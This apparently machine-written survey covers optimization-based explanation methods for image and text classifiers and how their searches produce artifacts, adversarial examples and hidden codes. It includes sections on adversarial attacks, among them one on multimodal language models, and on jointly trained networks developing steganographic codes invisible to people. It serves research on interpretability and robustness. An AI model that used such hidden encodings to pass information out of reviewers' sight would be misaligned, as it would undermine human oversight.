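# Optimization-based explanations that exploit the model they are meant to explain

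## How searching for an explanation can go wrong

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A person can learn almost nothing from the weights about why the network gave a particular answer, so researchers have built methods for explaining networks. Many of these methods search for an explanation. A computer starts with a candidate, such as a mask over a photograph or a handful of words from a document, feeds it to a network, measures how far the response is from the required one, and adjusts the candidate until the response is right. The result is called an optimized explanation. The search can produce the required response and still leave the reader with no understanding of what the network does, or with a false idea of it.

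### Scores and gradients

The simplest network to explain is a classifier, which takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An image classifier takes a photograph as a long row of pixel values and returns scores for perhaps a thousand classes, such as "robin" and "truck". A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The explained model is the network whose behavior someone wants to understand.

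The gradient of any chosen score with respect to an image gives the rate at which the score would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Training calculates gradients for the model's weights, while an explanation method keeps the weights fixed and calculates them for the input.

The gradient can serve as an explanation, as a map of the pixels that matter most, but Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out a problem with using it for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is just the list of weights. That list is the same for every photograph, so it cannot show which part of a particular photograph mattered. They instead chose a kind of change that means something to a person, such as blurring a region, and searched for the smallest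 such change with a large effect on the score.

### The common objective

Methods that look quite different share one form. The search chooses the explanation e that minimizes

loss(decoder(e)) + λ · complexity(e)

The decoder is the network that receives the explanation. It may be the explained model or a second network trained for the purpose. The loss is small when the decoder responds as required, and reversing it so that higher is better gives a fidelity score. The complexity term is the regularizer, a penalty on large, ragged or otherwise unwieldy explanations, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Fong and Vedaldi intended the regularizer to make the explanation hold beyond the samples used in the search. They also wanted it to favor explanations that are simple "and thus, hopefully, more interpretable", which assumes that simplicity helps interpretation.

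*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) uses this form to draw pictures of what a network computes. In one version, the loss is the distance between the network's internal response to the drawn picture and its response to a real photograph. In another, the loss falls as one chosen component of the network responds more strongly. The regularizer penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt jumps between neighboring pixels, as a rough proxy for how unnatural the picture looks. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) gives a general version for masks, with one loss for the part of the image the mask keeps, another for the part it removes, and penalties on the mask's size and roughness.

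The form also covers explanations without images. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by giving the smallest change to the facts that would have led to a different one. For example, a bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Here e is the altered application, the lending model is the decoder, and complexity is the distance from the real application. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treated explanation as communication. An explainer picks a few words from a text as the explanation, and a second network must work out from those words what the classifier predicted.

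In the objective, the decoder's response determines the loss, and the regularizer accounts for the human reader only through crude measures such as size or smoothness. Any e that produces the right response with a low enough penalty therefore satisfies the objective, whether or not anyone can make sense of it.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) shows what can happen when a search rewards only a model's confidence. The paper used an evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps any that raise a classifier's confidence in some class. With a classifier of handwritten digits, the search took fewer than 50 generations to find images that looked nothing like digits but received 99.99% confidence. With a classifier of everyday objects, the search used an encoding that tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations the median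 confidence was 88%, about what the network gives real photographs, but people could not have named the objects in the images. The same kind of encoding had produced recognizable pictures on a website where visitors picked the images they liked, and the classifier's first guess often matched the names those visitors gave. The encoding could therefore produce recognizable images, but the evolutionary search selected only for confidence.

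The unreadable images did contain some structure. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and a person who already knew the label could often see what the network had responded to. A classifier needs only the features that separate one class from the rest, and the search produced little else.

### Adversarial examples

A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found a more troubling kind of solution in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though they did not intend their search as an explanation. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier assign an image x to a wrong class l, by minimizing c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) while keeping the pixel values in their legal range. This objective matches the one above term for term: the altered image is e, the classifier is the decoder, and the size of the change is the complexity. Counterfactual explanations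 are generated in nearly the same way.

They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness. The network classified the altered images as ostriches. An input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a network's output changes greatly is called an adversarial example. Random changes affect the output far less. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

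Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an account that needs only arithmetic. Take a linear classifier for color photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. With three color values per pixel it reads 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose its weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. Now raise every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step the file can record, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. (Ignore the few values already at the end of their range.) Each change adds about 0.00004 to the score, and all of them push the same way:

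150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is a log-odds, as is usual for a two-class classifier, a move from −2.95 to +2.95 raises the probability from 5% to 95%. No one comparing the two photographs would see a difference. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel. With weights all 0.01 in size, the score would typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. Without this cancellation, the score moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the step, m the average absolute weight and n the number of inputs, so a search can move the score further on bigger images. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding information inside something that looks innocent.

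The same example shows that a regularizer may help little. The invisible change adds up to 150,528/255, or about 590 units. If all the weights are equal in size, pushing the values in a patch of roughly 14 by 14 pixels from one extreme to the other also adds up to about 590 units and moves the score by the same 5.9. A penalty on total change is therefore the same for a visible patch that a person could inspect as for the invisible change. A penalty on the largest single change pushes the search toward the invisible change, because each value in it changes so little.

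Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for many small pixel changes to add up to a large change in the output. They calculated one gradient, moved every pixel one small step in the direction of its sign, and changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, with a step no larger than the smallest bit of the image encoding. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the argument's main assumption, that an image and its adversarial version lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. The two images lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The argument still holds exactly for linear classifiers, but the cause is more complicated in deep networks, where the search also succeeds.

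Newer systems still have this weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked models that answer questions about images and write captions for them. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 reduced the performance of models without special protection to near zero. Models built around an image-reading component trained on adversarial images throughout a very large training run did better. They scored 28 points higher than earlier defenses on CIDEr, a measure of how well a caption agrees with human captions, and 11.7% higher in question-answering accuracy under strong attack. The test system, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is small and old by 2026 standards, so these figures don't show how vulnerable the best current models are.

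### Artifacts and hidden codes

What goes wrong in an optimized explanation depends largely on whether the decoder changes during the search.

When the decoder is frozen, as it is when the explained model serves as its own decoder, the search can exploit only responses that the network already has. The typical failure is then an artifact, a pattern that the explanation itself introduces and that triggers a response the network would not give to ordinary inputs. Fong and Vedaldi found that their objective was "strongly attracted" to artifacts, so that masks meant to delete evidence from a photograph added new structure to it instead. There are many artifacts to find because a classifier is trained on natural images, and outside them the network is, as Mahendran and Vedaldi put it, essentially "unspecified". An artifact shows a real response of the network, but it reveals little about why the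 network gave its answer to the original photograph.

Training an explainer on many images, instead of running a new search for each, does not always prevent it from exploiting the classifier. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) proposes a trained masking network partly because direct search overfitted each image and needed a large smoothness penalty to keep out adversarial artifacts. But Phang and colleagues warn that a masking network can also learn to perturb images in ways that produce the desired output from a fixed classifier without producing a sensible map. When they trained maskers against a fixed classifier solely to spoil its prediction, the masks located the object extremely poorly.

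If the decoder trains alongside the explainer, the two can jointly develop a hidden code, which they cannot do when the decoder is frozen. The code is information in the explanation that the decoder uses but that a plain reading does not show. It develops because both adjust to lower the same loss, and any regularity that carries the answer from the explainer to the decoder lowers that loss, even if it means nothing to a person. This joint adjustment is called co-adaptation.

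Images have plenty of room for such a code. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, trained one network to hide messages in images and another to recover them. Together, the networks could transmit 52 bits in a gray patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with fewer than one wrong bit in 100,000 and no visible trace. Identifying one class out of a thousand takes only ten bits. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hidden information even in the outputs of image-translation networks that were not trained to hide anything. Artifacts and codes can both arise without any intent to deceive, because both can lower the training loss.

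Treviso and Martins worried that an explainer and reader trained together would learn a "trivial protocol". They barred very common words from the messages and, by the end of training, gave the explainer the classifier's prediction only 20% of the time. This worked well on movie reviews, where people who saw only the selected words matched the classifier's prediction 96.75% of the time, against 98.5% for the machine reader. On a task where the reader must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the machine reader matched the classifier 93.5% of the time and people 58%. Part of that gap arises because a machine reader can reach about 74% from the second sentence alone, without any message. But with the three other explainers tried on the same classifier, the machine reader never led people by more than seven points. Joint training therefore seems to have caused most of the gap, which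 was found only by testing the explanations on people.

Artifacts and hidden codes can overlap. In *Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, Kishore, Chen and colleagues (2022) imperceptibly altered images so that even a frozen network with random weights decoded a message they had chosen. The distinction still helps in checking an explanation, because artifacts seem to transfer between networks more readily than codes do. When Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial examples made for one digit classifier to others, the others misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. A detector with the weights of Zhu and colleagues' network spotted its altered images 98% of the time, but with access only to five networks that differed only in their random starting points, it did no better than chance. Testing an explanation on an independent decoder, one that never trained with the explainer,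 is therefore a reasonable way to check for a hidden code, but an artifact may pass the test.

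## Masks that change the prediction by creating artifacts

A mask over a photograph keeps some parts and deletes others. The search for a mask runs against a frozen classifier, so the main danger is artifacts, which researchers found in the first masks of this kind.

### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi gave each pixel a mask value m between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it completely. Write x for the photograph, Φ(x, m) for the photograph after masking, and f_c for the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the classifier lose the object:

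minimize λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(Φ(x, m))

The sum measures how much the mask deletes, and the second term is the probability that remains. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part of the photograph that is enough for recognition:

minimize λ · Σm − f_c(Φ(x, m))

Preservation and deletion masks can cover quite different regions. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal's *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, part of one seal's whiskered face kept the classifier over 90% confident of "seal", while the deletion mask had to cover a much larger region to remove all the seals.

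A classifier needs a complete image, so deleting a region means putting something else there. Fong and Vedaldi tried three replacements. The first fades each pixel x toward a constant average color μ, using m·x + (1 − m)·μ, where m is the mask value at that pixel. The second fades it toward random noise. The third blurs the image more strongly where the mask is lower, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

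In one of their examples, a photograph of a cup that the classifier GoogLeNet recognized with high confidence, the search combined all three replacements and returned a mask with highly structured swirls along the cup's rim. In another, a photograph of a tall pole against the sky, the search used a constant color. It left the pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, which were enough to spoil the prediction. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, identify the pole as a maypole and count such artifacts as one of the method's two drawbacks, alongside the need to choose the weights in its objective.

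A mask can change the prediction by creating artifacts even though it only fades pixels toward a replacement, as the linear classifier from the previous section shows. A mask value of 0.99 moves a color value 1% of the way to the average. If the value lies 0.4 from the average, it changes by 0.004, about one of the 255 steps in an image file. The search can choose to fade only the values where fading lowers the score. If that is half of the 150,528 values, and the mask can treat each one separately, the score falls by about 3. This would lower a probability from 95% to about 50%, with no visible change to the photograph.

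### Four defenses

Fong and Vedaldi used four defenses together. The first is random jitter, which shifts the photograph under the mask by up to three pixels at each step, so the search has to find a mask that works on average across these shifts. A fine pattern should lose its effect when the photograph moves because it depends on lining up with particular pixels, whereas a masked region the size of a dog's head still covers the head after such a small shift.

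The second is a total-variation penalty, which raises each difference between neighboring mask values to a power β and adds up the results. They set β to 3, which favors gradual edges. A jump from 0 to 1 between two pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over ten equal steps adds 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01.

However, that choice heavily penalizes visible holes with hard edges but barely penalizes faint textures. Suppose a mask of 224 by 224 pixels has a faint checkerboard pattern in which neighbors differ by 0.01. Each of the roughly 100,000 neighboring pairs adds 0.000001 to the penalty, for a total of 0.1. With the weight that Fong and Vedaldi used, this adds 0.001 to the objective, whereas spoiling the prediction can lower it by almost 1. A sharp-edged square hole 50 pixels wide would add 2 to the objective.

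A low-resolution mask prevents artifacts made of fine texture. The search optimizes only 28 × 28 = 784 values. The program then enlarges this grid eightfold in each dimension and blurs it, so the mask cannot contain texture finer than about eight pixels.

The last defense is to use blur as the replacement. A constant color or noise can create strong contrast wherever the mask changes, but blur mostly removes contrast that was already there. The full objective is

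minimize λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + average over shifts τ of f_c(Φ(x shifted by τ, M))

where ∇m stands for the differences between neighboring mask values and M is the enlarged, blurred mask. The standard settings were λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, with 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The search began from a centered disk, the smallest that suppressed the class 99% as well as blurring the whole image.

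The search that produced the maypole mask used the same λ₁, λ₂ and β, so the penalties alone did not prevent the artifact at these weights. The other defenses must have contributed a good deal.

To test whether the masks depended on artifacts, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further, reduced them to black and white, and applied them to 5,000 images with all three replacements. The class probability fell quickly with each replacement, although the search had used only blur. Faint patterns would not have survived the simplification, so this is good evidence that the masks usually covered a region that mattered, but weaker evidence that their exact outlines were right. The defenses also had a drawback, because the method did not give useful maps for very small objects. Fong and Vedaldi attributed this to the penalties on size and roughness.

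### Evidence that deletion adds

Dabkowski and Gal, working at the same time, produced an artifact that a person could hardly see. A classifier confidently recognized a tabby cat in a photograph, but no longer recognized it after the mask slightly changed the image.

They also saw a more general problem, which arises even when no search is exploiting the model. Every way of removing evidence also adds some. Painting a region green, for example, may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". A change in the score can therefore come from the replacement as well as from what it covered. Blurring instead removes too little evidence from pictures of seashores or mountains, where the evidence lies in broad shapes that remain visible.

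To fix this, they drew a new replacement each time, using a heavily blurred copy of the photograph in half the cases and a random color with added noise in the rest. A mask tuned to one replacement would then fail on the next. They reported that this greatly improved their masks.

They also proposed a check that keeps the mask away from the classifier altogether. It takes the smallest rectangle around the preserved region, crops the photograph to it, enlarges the crop and asks the classifier for the class. If the crop covers a fraction a of the image and the class gets probability p, the score is

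log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

and lower is better. A pattern in the mask cannot help here, because the classifier sees only original image content. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, their masks scored 0.318, against 0.451 for plain gradients and 0.645 for a fixed box in the center. But the best score, 0.284, went to boxes that people had drawn around the objects without consulting the classifier. The check rewards a tight box around the object, then, and it cannot confirm any detail inside the box.

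Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network on 250,000 images and argued that it acts as "some sort of a 'regulariser'", because some patterns are harder for it to produce than others. This is plausible because a network that must handle every photograph cannot memorize an adversarial pattern for each one. However, they did not test this effect separately from the total-variation penalty, random replacements and quarter-resolution mask that they also used in training. They built the ImageNet masker on a frozen network that already recognized objects, although a version trained from scratch on small images also gave readable masks.

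There is also a reason to doubt that clean masks from such a network describe the classifier. When Dabkowski and Gal always gave the masker the correct class, it ignored the class and masked the dominant object. They had to supply a false class 30% of the time and train the masker to return an empty mask for it. As Phang and colleagues' results also suggest, the training objective decides whether the masks are useful, and a neat outline of an object may come from what the masker knows about objects. (A mask can also carry the answer in its shape, a separate problem that arises with feature selectors.)

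### Masks of a fixed size

The weighted objective adds a probability, an area and a roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, with no way to tell which is right. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) removed the trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For an area of 10%, for example, they search the sufficiently smooth masks of that size for the one that gives the highest class score. They repeat this for several areas and call the smallest mask that keeps the original score an extremal perturbation.

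To hold the mask to a chosen area, the method sorts all the mask values and penalizes any difference from the ideal list, which for an area of 10% is 90% zeros and 10% ones. The penalty is so heavy that its exact weight hardly matters. Ordinary blurring would lower the values in a small patch of ones, so the method smooths the mask by setting each pixel to the largest nearby mask value after multiplying each value by a factor that falls with distance. A one remains a one, and the mask provably cannot change faster than the factor does.

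They evaluated the masks partly with the "pointing game", which checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the object that people labeled. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the method scored 88.0% with one classifier and 88.9% with another. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method, scored 86.6% and 90.4%. Fong and Vedaldi's earlier masks had not been competitive on this test.

The pointing game can't rule out artifacts, and neither can the other results. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. Perhaps the rest of the photograph lowered the score, or perhaps the border between sharp and blurred areas looked like quills. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Fong and colleagues also found that larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones for 98.45% of images, and concluded that classifiers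 usually accumulate evidence steadily. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search also chooses the added pixels and can usually find some that don't lower the score. The masks changed when Fong and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, which shows that the masks depend on the classifier, but artifacts would depend on it too.

Shapes with smooth outlines can also be used for attacks. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) describes shapes by a limited number of wave components and optimizes them for several purposes. One is to find the smallest window through which a classifier still recognizes an object, and another is to make a patch that attacks an object detector. A shape from this family could therefore count as an explanation or an adversarial example, depending on what it was optimized for.

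### How much smoothing is enough

Fixing the area removes one weight, but someone still has to choose how smooth the masks should be. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, pointed out that the examples for extremal perturbations use at least five fixed numerical constants. Their method searches for a sequence of masks that replaces the photograph with a blurred version bit by bit, at a constant rate. The sequence's score is the average class probability along the way, so a good sequence replaces the important parts last.

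Adversarial masks appeared here as well. Sagemüller and Verdier smoothed every mask after every step, and strong enough smoothing largely prevented the adversarial ones. But they found "no a-priori way of telling how smooth it needs to be".

Too much smoothing also causes errors. In one photograph of a dog, heavy smoothing moved the mask toward a corner, so that its strongest point was in front of the dog's nose. The proposed explanation is that most of the edge of a blob in a corner lies outside the picture, where it doesn't count toward roughness. The mask looked clean and still included enough of the head to keep the prediction, so a reader couldn't tell from the mask that smoothing had shifted it.

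The researchers did find a way to check after the fact how much smoothing is needed. Adversarial sequences tend to have suspiciously high scores, so one can run the search on many images at several levels of smoothing and plot the scores. In a test on 100 photographs, a group of very high scores disappeared once the smoothing reached 5 pixels. Accuracy on the pointing game was best at 7 pixels, close to what the plot suggested. That test used pairs of sequences that the method holds close together, one that keeps the class and one that loses it. With another version of the score, more smoothing steadily reduced pointing accuracy until the researchers suppressed the image borders to counter the drift into corners. The plot therefore gives a minimum level of smoothing for a set of images, but it cannot show that a single mask is free of artifacts. On 1,000 photographs from the COCO collection,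 the method scored 49.3% in the pointing game, against 57.1% for Grad-CAM.

The pointing game is a doubtful basis for choosing the smoothing in any case. Sagemüller and Verdier note that maps that point away from the object may be the most informative, because the classifier may really be using the background. For example, Fong and Vedaldi's mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the probability more than blurring the jar, and the training photographs for the class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. Tuning the smoothing until masks covered the named object might have hidden this finding.

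### Fine masks without smoothing

Some classifiers depend on details that a smooth mask cannot separate, such as the wires of a fence or tiny bleeding points in the eye. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a method, FGVis, that sets every pixel separately and has no smoothness penalty. It restricts what may happen inside the classifier. If a unit in the network had activation h(x) on the original photograph, its activation on the masked image e must satisfy

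0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x)

with the signs reversed for negative activations. Existing features may weaken, but new ones may not appear. To leave the classifier unchanged, the method applies the rule only to the gradients and discards those that would push a unit out of its range.

Few defenses in this literature have been tested as directly as this one. The test started from a blank gray image and searched for parts of a photograph to reveal that would make the classifier predict the photograph's least likely class, such as a limousine for a picture of a lizard. Without the defense, the search succeeded on all 1,000 photographs with each of four classifiers. With it, the success rate was zero for three classifiers and 0.2% for the fourth.

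However, the test shows only that the search cannot easily create evidence for an absent class. In the deletion game, the search succeeds by weakening features, which the rule allows, and a nearly invisible change might weaken many of them at once. Wagner and colleagues found that deletion masks usually changed fewer pixels than preservation masks, because a prediction is easier to break than to support. They also reported that removing the pixels FGVis ranked highest lowered the class probability faster than removing those ranked highest by other methods. But FGVis had selected its pixels for nearly the same effect, so this result does not show whether they are real evidence or only fragile pixels.

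Two other results are more convincing because they check the explanations against outside information. Explanations for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans kept mainly edges. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the color channels in the original photographs, only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. This fits the explanations, although the test included only 42 buses and 21 minivans. The researchers also compared masks for photographs of the retina with lesions that four experts had marked. When a mask had to overlap the marked area by half, FGVis found small red dots in 86% of the images that had them, compared with 50% for a coarser method.

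*HyenaPixel* (2024), a paper on a new type of image classifier, applies the same filter to transformers, an architecture now common in image models. The resulting masks are smoother and denser than those for convolutional networks, which process images through small local windows. The paper shows these masks but does not repeat the test with false classes.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces a different method, ShearletX. It breaks the image into shearlets, which are small elongated patterns of many sizes, positions and directions. It then searches for a few shearlets that keep the prediction when the others are replaced with noise, and shows only those few as a picture. A mask over shearlets can keep the strings of a harp and drop the child sitting behind them, even where the two overlap.

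Most earlier work had judged artifacts by eye. Kolek and colleagues proposed to measure them with a "hallucination score":

edges in the explanation that are absent from the photograph ÷ edges in the photograph

A score of 0.2 means that the number of new edges is 20% of the number in the original image. In the clearest example, a search with no smoothness constraint drew an artificial barn on a photograph that the classifier had labeled "barn". The result keeps the prediction and looks like an explanation to a person, but its barn isn't the one in the photograph. On 500 ImageNet photographs, unsmoothed masks had extremely high scores and extremal perturbations had scores near zero. ShearletX scored slightly higher than extremal perturbations and added few visible edges. It also kept more of the class probability for the amount of image information it retained, but it took five times as long.

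Masking shearlets provably cannot create an edge in an idealized image of unlimited resolution. Shearlets contribute less as they get finer, and this decline is rapid where the image has no edge and slow where it has one. A mask can only multiply each contribution by a bounded number, so it cannot turn a rapid decline into a slow one. The theorem holds approximately for real images, as the measured scores confirm.

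Edges are only one kind of artifact, though. The tabby cat mask was too faint to show any edges, and the theorem does not exclude faint changes to many shearlets at once. The arithmetic for linear classifiers also applies to shearlets, because a weighted sum of pixels is also a weighted sum of shearlets. The penalty on using many shearlets and the random noise that replaces the dropped ones keep the search from such solutions. A low hallucination score therefore rules out the artificial barn but not every adversarial mask.

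### Recent masks and the choice of replacement

Recent methods still combine these defenses but apply them less rigidly. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, let the search choose how smooth the mask is at each location. Every word or pixel has a weight and a width, and the width determines how far the weight spreads to its neighbors. The objective rewards large widths but allows small ones where a sharp boundary helps. It also requires the kept part to support the class and the removed part not to. For text, the method replaces removed words with a padding symbol, which the classifier learned to ignore in training, and it adds noise and sets some mask values to 0 or 1 at random. Choosing widths locally probably reduces the harm a uniform setting would do, but someone must still decide how much to reward width.

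*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) replaces the smoothness penalty with randomness. Its method, SEAMS, optimizes a full-resolution mask and fills the removed parts with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. At every step, it draws new distortions and also crops, rotates and recolors the combined image. The mask must keep the network's output close to the original under these random changes, while a penalty keeps the visible area small.

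Trędowicz and colleagues tested the masks by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling the rest with noisy estimates from neighboring pixels, which the search had not done. For one classifier, the average probability of the class was 74.2% with their masks, compared with 23.7% for extremal perturbations and 56.4% for the best competitor. This is strong evidence that the kept pixels support the prediction, but it is less clear what their exact pattern means. Masks from repeated runs on the same network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, while masks for two different networks correlated only at about 0.3. Trędowicz and colleagues take this to mean that the networks rely on different evidence. However, masks that exploited quirks of each network would also agree between runs and differ between networks, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

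They also found that a search of only 50 steps, a tenth of the number in the main comparison, scored 79.6% on the same kind of test. The score fell with more steps, although a longer search should do better if it only refines the explanation. One likely reason is that later steps fit the mask to the replacements used in the search, despite the randomness. They also caution that a mask is sufficient only when combined with the method's way of filling in the rest of the input.

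Using a more realistic replacement does not solve the problem. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) studies explanations that delete segments of a photograph and fill the gaps with LaMa, a network that generates plausible content. The segments often missed a thin border of the object. In a picture of rose hips, that border was enough for LaMa to paint the fruit back in, so the classifier still received an image of the fruit. Expanding the deleted area by a few pixels made LaMa fill it with background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. Kolek and colleagues had avoided such fillers for a related reason. If the filler restores the relevant part, a mask can delete that part without changing the prediction, and the explanation then omits what the classifier used.

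## Simplified inputs that convince the model but not a person

The masks in the previous section could fade each pixel slightly, which let them add faint patterns to a photograph. Other methods delete parts of the input entirely and leave the rest unchanged, until only the parts that the prediction supposedly needs remain. The model often still gives its original answer when shown only these parts, even when a person can make almost no sense of them.

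### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed explaining a decision by a small set S of input features, such as words or pixels, that is enough to produce it. The condition is

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where f is the model's score for its decision, τ is a chosen threshold, and x_S is the input with every feature outside S replaced by its average value in the data. A set that meets this condition and contains nothing superfluous is a sufficient input subset.

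Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the search works in two stages. It first masks features one at a time, trying all the remaining features at each step and choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least, until all are masked. This stage continues even after the score drops below τ, because the score sometimes recovers when more features disappear. The search then restores features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, and stops as soon as the score reaches τ. Removing any single feature from the final subset brings the score below τ, although a smaller subset may exist. To look for separate evidence, the procedure masks this subset and starts again, until the rest of the input can no longer reach τ.

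The first results were readable. For a network that predicted how highly a beer review rated the aroma, typical subsets were "smell amazing wonderful" and "grapefruit mango pineapple". For networks that predicted where certain proteins bind to DNA, the subsets matched known binding patterns better than other methods' explanations did across 422 datasets. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applies the same criteria to language models for programming tasks.

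When Carter and colleagues gave one network's subsets to a second network that did the same task about equally well, the second network usually did not reach the same decision.

### Photographs reduced to scattered pixels

The remainders were much harder to read in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). The study used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and three convolutional networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. At a 99% confidence threshold, the average remainder contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

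The researchers then kept only the 5% of pixels in each image that the search had removed last. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, compared with about 95.2% of the full photographs, and all three networks were slightly more confident on the reduced images. Four people looked at reduced versions of 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. People recognize about 94% of the full photographs.

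The search is too slow for the larger photographs in ImageNet, where it would need about four billion evaluations per image. A faster version ranks the remaining pixels by gradient and masks 100 at a time. An average of 9.1% of the image was enough for Inception v3, a widely used classifier, to reach 90% confidence. The pixels that supported "pizza" lay mostly on the outline of the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

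Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that look irrelevant to a person. They also found it in a transformer and in a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

The positions of the remaining pixels are less trustworthy than the finding that those pixels are sufficient. For ResNet20, the pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image only because the search broke ties in a fixed order. Adding tiny random noise to the scores moved them toward the center. On CIFAR-10, the faster search also favored the edges more than the original search did. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that both searches return sufficient pixels. But they also inferred from subsets near the borders of ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. That evidence is weak because they found the subsets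 with the faster search.

### Questions reduced to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did something similar with text. Their method, input reduction, uses the gradient to estimate how much the model's confidence would fall without each word. It then removes the least important word and repeats both steps for as long as the prediction stays the same. It also follows up to five alternative removals at each step to find the shortest possible remainder.

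They tried it on three tasks in which the model takes two inputs, and they shortened only one. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a passage in a paragraph, and in VQA, it answers a question about an image. The search shortened the question in both tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and the search shortened the second sentence.

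The reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 for SNLI. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still marked the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

Crowd workers did much worse with the shortened inputs. Their score on SQuAD, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76% to 41%. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 76% to 28% where the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 55% to 53% where the two were unrelated. Workers also chose between each shortened input and a version of the same length made by deleting words at random. They picked the non-random version about half the time in most cases, and 62% of the time on VQA.

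The model still had the whole paragraph, image or first sentence, so "did" was not its only evidence. A paragraph may contain one passage that looks like an answer to almost any question, and a model needs very little of the question to pick it. The models in this study were small networks that predate large language models, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

### Real evidence or meaningless output

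When the remainder makes no sense to people, the model may still rely on it because those pixels or words correlate with the label in the data. Alternatively, the search may have left the range of inputs where the model's output is meaningful. The CIFAR-10 networks were never trained on a gray square with 51 colored dots, and a search through many such squares can find some that happen to score highly.

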